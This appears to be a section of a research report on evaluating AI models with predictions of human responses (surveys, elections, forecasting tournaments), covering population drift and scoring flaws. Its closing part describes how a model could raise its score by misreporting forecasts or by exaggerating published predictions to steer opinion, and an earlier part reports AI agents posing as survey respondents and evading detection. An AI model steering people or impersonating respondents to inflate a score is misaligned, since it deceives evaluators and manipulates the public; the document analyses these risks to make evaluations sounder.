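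3. Freeze the predictions. Record the model version, the prompt and any documents the model could read, then deposit everything in a dated public archive. If publishing a prediction could influence the respondents, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file instead and release the file later.
4. Collect the responses as planned.
5. Score the model and the baselines on every question, and report how uncertain the comparison is.

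For example, a laboratory might plan to ask 1,000 adults whether they support a new tax on sugary drinks. Last year 52% did, which serves as the baseline. The model predicts 46% and the survey finds 48%, so the model is off by 2 points and the baseline by 4. With 1,000 respondents, the survey result has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so this one question is weak evidence that the model is better. The laboratory would need to repeat the test with dozens of questions, preferably on different subjects.

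Resolution rules matter because some questions always turn out to be unusable. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions. If organisers could choose which questions to drop after seeing the forecasts, they could change the result, even unintentionally.

A laboratory can use each question as a clean test only once, because the results may enter the training data of later models after they are published. An anchor therefore needs a steady supply of new questions, which adds to its cost.

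### Simulated voters in 14 Senate races

Verasight ran a prospective test on 14 competitive US Senate elections in November 2026. For each state, it drew 1,000 voter descriptions from a detailed breakdown of the population, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and recent national figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol estimated, as probabilities, how each described person would vote. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with preliminary results as of 5 November.

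| Measure | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in favour of Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the difference between the two main parties' vote shares. If a candidate wins 52% to 48%, a forecast of a tie misses the margin by 4 points, although it misses each share by only 2. The root mean square gives extra weight to large misses. The polling averages come from the day Verasight froze the forecasts, so both were five weeks old by election day.

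Verasight concludes that the simulated voters did not match real polls. The result supports this only weakly, because calling one more winner out of 14 could easily be luck. The errors in different states are also related, since both methods overestimated Republicans on average. Subtracting each method's average lean from its forecasts reduces the typical error to about 6.0 points for the simulated voters (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 for the polls. About half of the polls' advantage therefore came from their smaller nationwide error. An election with a different nationwide error might favour the simulated voters.

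Verasight also sells surveys, so it benefits if simulated respondents do badly. It had limited room to influence the outcome, because it froze the forecasts in advance and other people counted the votes. But it chose the simulation method, and a company that sells simulated respondents might have designed a better one. Having several companies enter the same test would be useful.

Differences between demographic groups among the simulated voters mostly ran in the right direction (the correlation with a large voter survey was 0.79) but were too small. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports earlier Verasight experiments in which the model pulled every group towards an even split. The overall error was 6.6 points, but it was 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The Pew Research Center, by contrast, found that digital twins exaggerated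 group differences. How researchers obtain the answers may explain part of this contrast. In the Senate test, Verasight used probabilities instead of one answer per person, which can preserve disagreement within a group but may make the estimates too cautious.

It is also hard to tell how much GPT-6 Sol contributed. The population breakdown already reflected how each state had voted in 2024, and a forecast based on those results alone might have done reasonably well. To measure the model rather than the whole forecasting system, an evaluator should include that forecast as a baseline.

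An election is useful as an anchor because officials count all the valid votes, so there is almost no sampling error and a perfect forecast is possible in principle. An error of 8.3 points therefore leaves plenty of room for better models to improve. But elections are infrequent, and many of the same surprises affect neighbouring races.

### Contests to predict human behaviour

Researchers were running prospective tests of theories about people well before language models could be included. In *A Choice Prediction Competition*, Erev, Ert, Roth and colleagues (2010) challenged other scientists to predict how people would choose between gambles. They drew two sets of choice problems at random from the same distribution and ran an experiment on each. They published the data from one experiment, along with the scores of several baseline models, and fourteen teams competed to predict the results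 of the other.

A variant of prospect theory made the best predictions when people read a description of the odds. When people had to learn the odds from experience, the best predictions came from models in which people rely on small samples of what they have seen. Selecting the problems at random was important because a theorist could otherwise choose problems that suit a favourite theory.

A later contest also allowed machine learning. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Human Decisions with Behavioral Theories and Machine Learning*, found that the best predictions came from machine-learning systems that used psychological theories as inputs. A language model tested on new gambles should therefore be compared with a specialised model of this kind, as well as with a guess that treats every option as equally likely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low *SimBench* score on gambles suggests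 this would be a demanding comparison.

Predicting how a whole society will change is harder, even for experts. In *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked teams of social scientists to forecast a year of monthly trends in areas such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The 86 teams in the first round received historical data, and 120 teams took part in a second round six months later.

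On average, the scientists did no better than simple statistical models, such as the historical average or a forecast that the latest value will not change. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the specific topic, used simple models and based their predictions on past data. Matching social scientists is a low standard for an AI model on questions like these, because it could do so by predicting no change.

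### How AI compares with professional forecasters

General forecasting tournaments are the largest source of prospective evidence about AI. Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, in which AI bots compete with each other and with ten professional forecasters who qualified through strong records in earlier tournaments.

In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus gave the professionals three days to forecast each question. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so that bots could not qualify through luck on the questions used for the comparison. It then combined the forecasts within each team, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

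On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score against the professionals is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots score −22. This scoring rule is proper because it is based on the difference between the teams' log scores.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
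|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest difference between the bots and the professionals is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). A score of −0.26 means that the bots gave the actual outcomes about 0.3% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did, compared with about 18% less in the second quarter of 2025.

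Despite the statistical tie, either team could have a modest advantage, since the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −6.6 to 6.1 for the summer score. Four individual professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Combining only the best bots was also important, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Other contests also show AI at or near the level of the best people. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reached this conclusion about the institute's own benchmark, which compares models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, and that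 AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the public leaderboard shows the same standings. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems had taken the top two places when the Cup ended in September, the first time an AI had won.

### How many of these questions are about human responses?

The answer depends first on which outcomes count as human responses. Election and opinion poll results clearly do. A government's decision also fits the definition, because a specified group chooses it, but predicting one cabinet's decision is quite different from predicting how a million people will vote. Company sales depend on production and supply as well as many customers' choices.

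Metaculus lists 17 categories for its spring questions, including elections, politics, space and natural sciences, but doesn't say how many questions are in each. Of five example questions, two depend on a decision by a small group (whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public, and whether Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk), two depend partly on consumers (Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol), and one is about global temperature. None is about a vote or a poll. Metaculus chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of question is in the whole tournament.

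Even exact numbers for each category would not show how many questions depend on survey answers or votes. More than 80 of the 334 questions in Lu's main dataset were about politics and governance. One type asked whether a presidential candidate's favourability rating would be above a certain level, which depends on survey answers, while another asked when the candidates would debate, which depends on a few campaign officials. Questions about film awards belong under arts and recreation, although awards are often decided by vote.

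Eleven of Lu's 12 models had better Brier scores on politics than on economics. The political questions may have been easier, or the models may be good at predicting people. To tell which, an evaluator would need to compare the models with human forecasters on the same questions within each category.

The overall tie therefore can't show that AI matches professionals on human-response questions. If 25 of 99 questions were about votes and polls, and the bots trailed by 15 points on those but led by 5 on the other 74, the average difference would be −0.05 points, almost a tie. The average could also be near zero if the bots led by a lot on votes and polls but trailed slightly on the rest. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes a similar but broader point: researchers still need to learn how far AI's success extends beyond traditional forecasting questions.

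Metaculus could help by labelling each question before it opens, according to whether the answer depends on a vote, a survey, a decision by a few people or none of these. But one season would probably not provide enough questions. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% interval extended about 3.6 points either side of the average. With only 25 questions and similar variation, it would extend about 7 points, so the organisers could easily miss a 5-point difference. Combining several seasons would narrow the interval, but the bots are changing quickly, so the result would describe a mixture of old and new ones.

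Good results on elections would also need careful interpretation, because tournament bots search the news and can find recent polls there. A bot that slightly adjusts the polling average is relying mostly on pollsters who have already asked people. Verasight, by contrast, used simulated voters in place of polling. Both approaches produce a forecast that anyone can check, but they test different abilities. A laboratory that wants to know how well its model understands people should also record a prediction made without access to polls.

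## What happens to the test when the population changes?

Population drift is a change over time in who answers, or in how they answer, that makes stored responses out of date. People may change their minds, and the panel that supplied the answers may gain and lose members. An evaluator who reuses stored answers is therefore testing a model on what people used to say. A laboratory that uses human-response tasks as an anchor wants a falling score to mean that the model has changed, but drift can also lower the score of an unchanged model.

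Four kinds of drift can look the same in a score:

- People change their opinions.
- Different people take the survey.
- AI supplies the answers, either because respondents ask a chatbot or because the "respondent" is an AI agent, a program that completes surveys on its own.
- Using AI changes people's own views, or how they express them.

### Splitting an eight-point miss

Suppose 60% of respondents said yes to a question in 2024, and a model predicted 60%. In 2026 the same model still predicts 60%, but 52% say yes in an opt-in panel, whose members sign up online to take surveys for small rewards. In a probability sample, for which a pollster picks people at random from a list of nearly the whole population, 55% say yes.

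If the panel and the probability sample both gave 60% in 2024, the evaluator can divide the eight points:

- Opinion change, measured by the probability sample: 55 − 60 = −5 points
- Change in the panel relative to the probability sample: (52 − 55) − (60 − 60) = −3 points

The model has not changed, so it is no worse at predicting people than it was before. It did fail to anticipate a five-point shift in opinion, which is an error if the task was to predict opinion in 2026. The other three points are not evidence about the model.

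This division is valid only because the two samples agreed in 2024. If the probability sample had given 62% that year, the same 2026 results would imply a change of −7 points from opinion and only −1 from the panel. An evaluator who ran only the opt-in panel in 2024 can't tell which division is right.

Sampling error also limits what the evaluator can conclude. With 1,000 people in each of the four surveys, the opinion change has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a five-point fall is probably real. The panel change has a standard error of about 3.1 points because it combines all four surveys, so the three-point estimate could easily be noise. Each survey would need about 4,400 people for three points to be twice the standard error.

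On the panel's figures, drift raises the model's average log loss from 0.673 to 0.705 nats. About 0.013 of the increase comes from predicting 60% instead of 52%. The other 0.019 arises because people are now more evenly divided, which makes each answer harder to predict. Even a model that correctly predicted 52% would score worse than the 2024 model did before the drift.

In practice a laboratory will have retrained its model between the surveys, so it should keep a frozen copy of the old version and score both versions on the new responses. Drift affects both scores, so the difference between them is much better evidence about the retraining than the difference between this year's score and last year's.

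### When people change their minds

Surveys exist to measure drift in opinion, but that drift is hard to isolate because the surveys change too. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) gives a typical example. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 40% of the British public said they had used a large language model. In a different survey, which the polling company Ipsos ran for the BBC in 2026, the figure was 58%.

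Most of that 18-point rise is probably real, since these products were spreading quickly. But different organisations ran the two surveys, and nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the wording or the sample. If Ipsos had also asked its question in 2025 and found 45%, the rise would be 13 points.

### When different people answer

Opt-in panels are especially prone to bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and only want to finish quickly and collect the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of removing them. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 American adults from an opt-in source between 14 and 19 November 2024, just after the presidential election. Everyone could finish the survey, which let Mercer compare the results with and without each method.

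The trap questions covered four things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10% of respondents said they had done. A commercial prescreening service checked respondents' written answers, attention and devices before the survey began. For voter-file matching, Pew asked people for their names and addresses and looked for them in a national database of registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give these details, and Pew matched 73% of those who did.

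| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

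Many of the 15 questions were about uncommon characteristics, so hardly any honest respondent would say yes to ten of them. The extra support an option gets from being listed first should be close to zero if people read the whole list.

Trap questions and prescreening both improved the data, but voter-file matching made it slightly worse because it removed many good respondents along with the bad ones. People who refused to give the details needed for matching were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

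The true share of bogus respondents is unknown. Trap questions flagged 18%, but some bogus respondents will have answered all four correctly, and the prescreening service's much higher figure may include many people who were merely careless.

The voting results show that a sample can come close to the truth because its errors offset each other. Without screening, Trump and Harris were tied at 48%, close to the real result of about 50% to 48%. Genuine respondents favoured Harris too heavily, but bogus respondents favoured Trump and nearly cancelled out that error. If the panel company had removed the bogus respondents before its next survey, Harris would have gained several points even if no voter had changed their mind. Similarly, an opt-in panel and a probability sample that agreed in 2024 could later disagree because one of two opposite errors had disappeared.

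Bogus answers can also change with events. Respondents who said yes to ten or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points in this survey. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, similar respondents favoured Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many of them name whoever won. An evaluator comparing the two surveys could mistake this change for a large swing in opinion.

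It is less clear how fast the share of bogus respondents changes. In Pew's 2023 study, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, close to the 7% found in 2024 with 15 questions. In probability panels, the figure was between 1% and 2%. Two surveys with slightly different questions are weak evidence that the share is stable.

The errors are largest for groups that bogus respondents claim to belong to, especially young and Hispanic adults. In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the poll almost certainly wrong. A model that correctly predicted a much lower figure would have lost points.

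Some respondents are not in the target population. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who knew little English and took surveys for money. They traded advice and worker accounts on social networks. Some polls are also fabricated. According to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026), a firm called Median Strategies admitted that it had faked its polls in two prominent races, including a poll that showed a 23-point lead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. An evaluator who takes correct answers from published polls should check that those polls were actually conducted.

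### When AI supplies the answers

The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could complete online surveys while posing as a person. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the agent kept a consistent identity and evaded 99.8% of 6,000 attempts to detect it. Adding 10 to 52 such responses would have changed which candidate led in seven major national polls before the 2024 election, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

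That result exaggerates the danger to an anchor, because very few responses can change the leader in a close race. In a poll of 1,500 evenly divided people, 52 extra yes answers would raise the yes share from 50% to only 51.7%, and the evaluator would hardly notice the change in a model's score. But if agents supplied a fifth of the answers and all said yes, the share would rise to 60%.

Westwood showed what an agent can do, but not how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that research on the subject mixes up people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that stay undetected in a panel for months. They argue that nobody has demonstrated an agent of the last kind, because good platforms track each account's behaviour over time. One of the five authors works for Prolific,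 a company that recruits research participants, and another used to advise it.

Several studies have since tried to measure how many participants use AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans in July and August 2025 about their attitudes to drones. They looked for signs of pasted chatbot text and asked participants whether they had used AI. On the same five-minute survey, they suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants and found a similar rate, about 9%, even though the researchers had tried to deter AI use.

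*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* checked 5,200 responses from ten platforms for AI agents. Almost all the detections were on MTurk, and the flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which correctly classified all 125 AI and 124 human responses in a trial. Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific has not released the detector.

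The newest count, from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026), is higher. The researchers first gave 12 possible tests for AI to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. They kept the five that most agents failed but hardly any people failed, then counted the online respondents who failed at least one.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk | Other platforms |
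|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected AI-assisted answers | 8% | 83.7% | not tested |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Answers not typed by the participant | about 9% | not tested | not tested |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | AI agents and bots | 1% or less | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failed at least one of five AI tests | 6.0% | 41.0% | 8.6–19.6% |

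Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed a test, which is not significantly different from the 6% on Prolific but far below the rates on some other platforms. A failure doesn't always mean that an agent answered, because people at home sometimes paste text or look things up, which can make them fail too. This may explain much of the gap between the two most recent studies. The samples were also small. The 19.6% failure rate on Qualtrics comes from 102 people, so its 95% interval runs from about 12% to 27%.

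Some sophisticated agents may have escaped every test. An agent that an expert designed with full knowledge of the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the payment was only $1. That cost deters people who want the reward, at least until such agents become cheaper to run, but it does little to deter someone willing to pay to change a poll's result.

Evidence from psychology experiments is thinner still. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspected bots among 39 Prolific participants because of patterns in their reaction times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the same researchers agreed with a critic who had shown that those patterns were not enough to establish that bots had taken part.

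AI can change a survey's result when it supplies many of the answers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked people to rate how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After they removed respondents who had failed a test, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Tasks that measure ability or experimental effects are vulnerable too. In the keystroke study, participants suspected of having outside help outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If 9% of a sample gained that much, the average would rise by about 0.14 standard deviations, and people's ability would seem to have improved. The study's simulations suggest that undetected cheating at this level can shrink measured effects by 10%. A model that correctly predicted a Cohen's *d* of 0.50 would then appear to have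 overestimated an effect of 0.45.

### When AI changes what people think or write

People who consult a chatbot may end up giving more similar answers. In the drone survey, Xu and Malkin compared written answers about how drone operators should handle personal data. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, suspected AI-assisted answers had an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the rest. The suspected answers typically mentioned four themes, while the others mentioned one, but they were much less likely to ask for the data to be deleted (11.1% versus 29.6%). The two groups also differed significantly on six of nine multiple-choice questions about drones.

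These differences don't cleanly measure the effect of AI assistance. The published rates imply that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on MTurk, while 145 of the 153 other participants were on Prolific, so this is almost a comparison of the two platforms. The MTurk sample also had many other problems. For instance, 41% of its participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together. Suspected AI users also did worse on a simple comprehension question that chatbots answer easily, so many of them probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly.

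The pattern in the written answers is still plausible. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) also examined whether AI use makes participants' answers more uniform in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*. About a third of the people they surveyed reported using it. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers worry that a workplace survey on diversity could give a false picture of harmony because chatbots write politely about every group.

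More uniform answers are also easier to predict. If a growing share of respondents paste in chatbot text, a language model's predictions may improve even though it has learned nothing new about people. An evaluator who watches only for falling scores would miss this. A year-to-year decline in the variety of human answers would be one warning sign.

AI may affect people even when they aren't using it. Xu and Malkin cite research by Yakura and colleagues, which found that people increasingly use words that chatbots favour, such as "delve". *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes another effect, spillover, in which participants behave differently because they expect AI to be involved in the study. For example, someone who suspects that the other player in a bargaining game is a bot may feel no need to be fair.

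Much less is known about how far everyday AI use has moved opinions. Persuasion experiments usually measure what a chatbot can do when told to argue for a position, whereas ordinary users mostly ask for help with work, study and finding information. Any effect on their opinions could be large enough to matter over several years but too small to detect in one survey. In the 2026 British survey, 35% of people used a language model at least weekly. If that use had moved one in twenty of them from no to yes on some question, the national share answering yes would have risen by 1.75 points, about the standard error of a survey of 1,000 people.

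A laboratory could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning respondents to answer with or without a chatbot, then asking everyone the same questions a week later without one. The difference between the two groups' first answers would show how much the chatbot changed what people submitted. If the difference remained a week later, the chatbot would have changed people's views as well.

### Are AI-influenced answers errors?

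Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about rent control, reads the arguments and changes her answer from no to yes. If she would still say yes next week without the chatbot, yes is now her opinion. People also change their minds after reading a newspaper or talking to a neighbour, and pollsters don't treat their new opinions as mistakes. Her response determines the correct answer, so a model that still predicts no is out of date. It is reasonable to worry about one company's chatbot influencing millions of people, but that influence is not a measurement error.

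If an agent is not answering on behalf of a person, its answer to any question about what people think is an error, because there is no person whose preference it could express.

The difficult cases are in between, such as when a respondent pastes the question into a chatbot and submits its answer without thinking about it. The respondent did literally give that answer, but it reveals little about their preferences. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* makes a related distinction between AI that changes only the surface of an answer and AI that shapes how the person arrives at it. A chatbot that corrects someone's grammar leaves their opinion intact but spoils the answer for a researcher studying how people write.

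The evaluator therefore has to decide which response the task is about. It could be what American adults say without AI assistance, or what they submit when they complete the survey at home. Both are legitimate targets, but they may have different correct answers. A company forecasting its own staff survey needs the second, because its staff will probably use chatbots.

AI can make evidential responses better or worse guides to the fact. A mathematician who uses a model to check a proof may find a sign error she would have missed, which makes her verdict more reliable. But ten mathematicians who consult the same model may all repeat the same mistake. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their ten verdicts reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.8 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5)).

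The worst case is a panel that consults the model under evaluation or a closely related model. The model's prediction and the panel's verdict would then come partly from the same source, so agreement between them would be weak evidence of either the model's ability or the proof's correctness. This can happen even if the model does nothing to influence the responses to raise its score.

### Remedies and what they cost

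**Linking questions** are questions that an evaluator repeats, with identical wording and answer options, in every wave of a survey. They make the division into −5 and −3 points possible, if the evaluator asks them of both the opt-in panel and the probability sample each time. It helps to include some questions whose true answers barely change. For example, if the share of panel members who claim to have visited the International Space Station rises from 10% to 20%, the panel has changed, whether or not opinion has changed too.

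Repeated questions leave less room for new ones, and their wording can become dated. Because of contamination, they are also better for measuring drift than for scoring predictions. A single repeated question gives a noisy estimate of how the panel has changed, so the evaluator needs perhaps a few dozen of them on different subjects.

Fresh probability samples are the best defence against both bogus respondents and AI agents. Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center explains why in a Pew *Q&A* by comparing the rewards for fraud. Someone with five fake accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 a survey, could earn $30,000 a month. Pew picks home addresses at random, invites people by post and gives each person one account, so someone using AI to answer its surveys would earn about $22 a month.

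The drawback of random selection is the cost of recruiting people by post and letting them answer by phone if they prefer. Pew pays respondents an average of $11 per survey, so the rewards alone for 1,000 people come to about $11,000. Not every question needs random selection. Kennedy says that opt-in polls may give similar results to random-sample polls for all adults on a topic like presidential approval, but that they have given wrong results for young adults and for rare behaviours and beliefs. A poll that uses random selection can still be inaccurate if pollsters weight the answers badly.

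A laboratory can reduce the expense by running a small probability sample alongside a large opt-in one. SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* describes one way to do this. The survey company trains a program on the probability sample to recognise unusual combinations of answers, then flags opt-in respondents whose answers are more unusual than those of 99% of the probability sample. This should catch people who answer at random, but it would probably miss an agent that gives coherent answers, and it may also remove sincere people with rare combinations of views.

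The study of ten platforms found that panels that recruit their own members cost more per response but the least per response of acceptable quality. It also found that differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more than agents or AI assistance.

**Supervised in-person responses** give the strongest assurance that a person answered without help. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had research assistants collect such responses, and without them could not have known that some of their 12 tests flagged more than 16% of real people. But supervision requires staff and a room, and it limits the sample to people who live nearby and are willing to come. Some people may be less frank about sensitive subjects with a researcher present. A few hundred supervised respondents are therefore more useful as a comparison group than as a replacement for a national sample.

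Simple deterrents are cheaper but less certain to work. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, which could easily be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were low-quality, such as a bare "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

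Specifying a date for the target population takes almost no effort. Instead of "American adults", the task should say, for example, "adults living in the United States in March 2026, answering without AI assistance". The evaluator should give the model this date as well. Otherwise a model may lose points for accurately predicting opinion in 2024 when the evaluator wanted a prediction for 2026. The evaluator can also request predictions for both years. If the model gives 60% for 2024 and 56% for 2026, it has anticipated most of the change in opinion. If it gives 60% for both, it probably has no information about the later year, and the evaluator can repeat the test with recent news to see whether the prediction improves.

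## How can a model score well without predicting people better?

A model's scores on human-response tasks can rise even if it understands people no better. The scoring rule may reward the model for misreporting its prediction, or the prediction may influence the people who supply the correct answer. A developer may train the model to win approval, or test many versions and publish only the best result. The model may also find the answers. All of this can happen without any intention to cheat, because training and selection favour whatever raises the score.

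### When the rules reward a false report

A proper scoring rule encourages honest probabilities, but combining scores can remove this property. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) reports this flaw on several forecasting websites, including Good Judgment Open. Forecasters there can change a prediction every day, and the website averages their Brier scores over the days the question was open. Although each day's score is proper, the average is not, because a question that resolves early is open for fewer days.

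Their worked case is a question with a 10% chance of resolving as yes after two weeks. Otherwise it resolves as no after a year. A forecaster reports a probability *p* for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened by then, 0% for the other 50. If the event happens, the average score is (1 − *p*)². If it doesn't, the early report counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected score, where lower is better, is

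0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

An honest report of 10% gives 0.081. The best possible score is 0.026, which the forecaster gets by reporting 74%. The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. If there is a 1% chance that the event happens on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is about 88%. (The paper gives 99.86%, but its own formula produces the lower figure.)

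Weighting each day by the question's planned length instead of its actual length fixes this. An early yes then also counts for only 2 weeks out of 52, and 10% is again the best forecast to report. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had already raised the problem during the US government forecasting programme in which it competed, but that other participants had voted to keep the rule.

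Some questions about public opinion have the same structure. "Will the president's approval rating fall below 35% before the end of next year?" can end early only if the answer is yes. An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking what the approval rating will be on a fixed date.

Prizes can also reward dishonest reports, even when the scoring rule is proper. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one forecaster knew the true distribution of every outcome and 30 others did not. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting the forecast on one question, and 17.3% when distorting two. These were the best of many distortions tried, so luck may explain a little of the gain. The incentive to distort a single question was much weaker once the tournament had about ten questions.

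*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that people also misreport this way in real contests. One remedy is a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets, so forecasters gain from every improvement, not only from finishing near the top.

A developer can create the same incentive without offering a prize. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, tests them on a handful of questions and keeps the one with the highest score. Versions that make bold predictions will often do badly, but one of them is more likely to come first. The developer should use many questions and check that the winner stays ahead on new ones.

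A forecaster can also improve its average by choosing which questions to answer. If an event has a 40% chance of happening, even someone who knows this exactly expects a Brier score of 0.24. A forecaster whose average is 0.16 should therefore expect a better average if it skips the question. Evaluators can prevent this by requiring an answer to every question.

A forecaster can also climb a ranking by copying the crowd, if the rules reward making many predictions. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, who was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that someone could reach its top 100 within a few months by entering the community's median forecast on every question. They point out that such copying also makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news. An evaluator can hide the crowd's forecast from the model, or give credit only for improving on it.

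### When the prediction changes the answer

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

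A biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast illustrates the mathematics, and the same arithmetic works for a poll. Suppose 70% of people would say yes if nobody published a forecast. Some people prefer to side with the majority, so each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 percentage points to the yes share.

| Published forecast | Share who then say yes | Expected Brier score |
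|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

A forecast of a 70% yes share becomes wrong when people read it, because the share then rises to 74%. If the forecaster raises the forecast to 74%, the share rises again, to 74.8%. Repeated corrections converge on 75%, where the forecast and the result agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable.

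But the forecaster scores better by announcing 83.3% than 75%, even though 83.3% overstates the result by almost seven points. The exaggeration pushes people closer to agreement, and a more one-sided population is easier to predict. A model trained on the results of its own published forecasts could learn to exaggerate like this. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning about a population from steering it, and here the score improves because of steering.

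Steering may be impossible to detect by comparing forecasts with outcomes. The stable forecast of 75% matches the result exactly, even though publishing it moved opinion by five points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

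People have already tried to move forecasts by publishing false information. Sempere and Lawsen describe a suspected fake poll from 2017 that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and finished at 70. If the task had been to predict that price, whoever published the poll would have had a large advantage over other forecasters.

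A forecast that nobody sees or acts on cannot influence people, so it cannot change its own correct answer. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is therefore too broad when it states that performative predictions occur whenever a prediction concerns people. A widely used model may still influence opinion in general, even if a particular forecast is kept secret.

### Scoring only the predictions nobody saw

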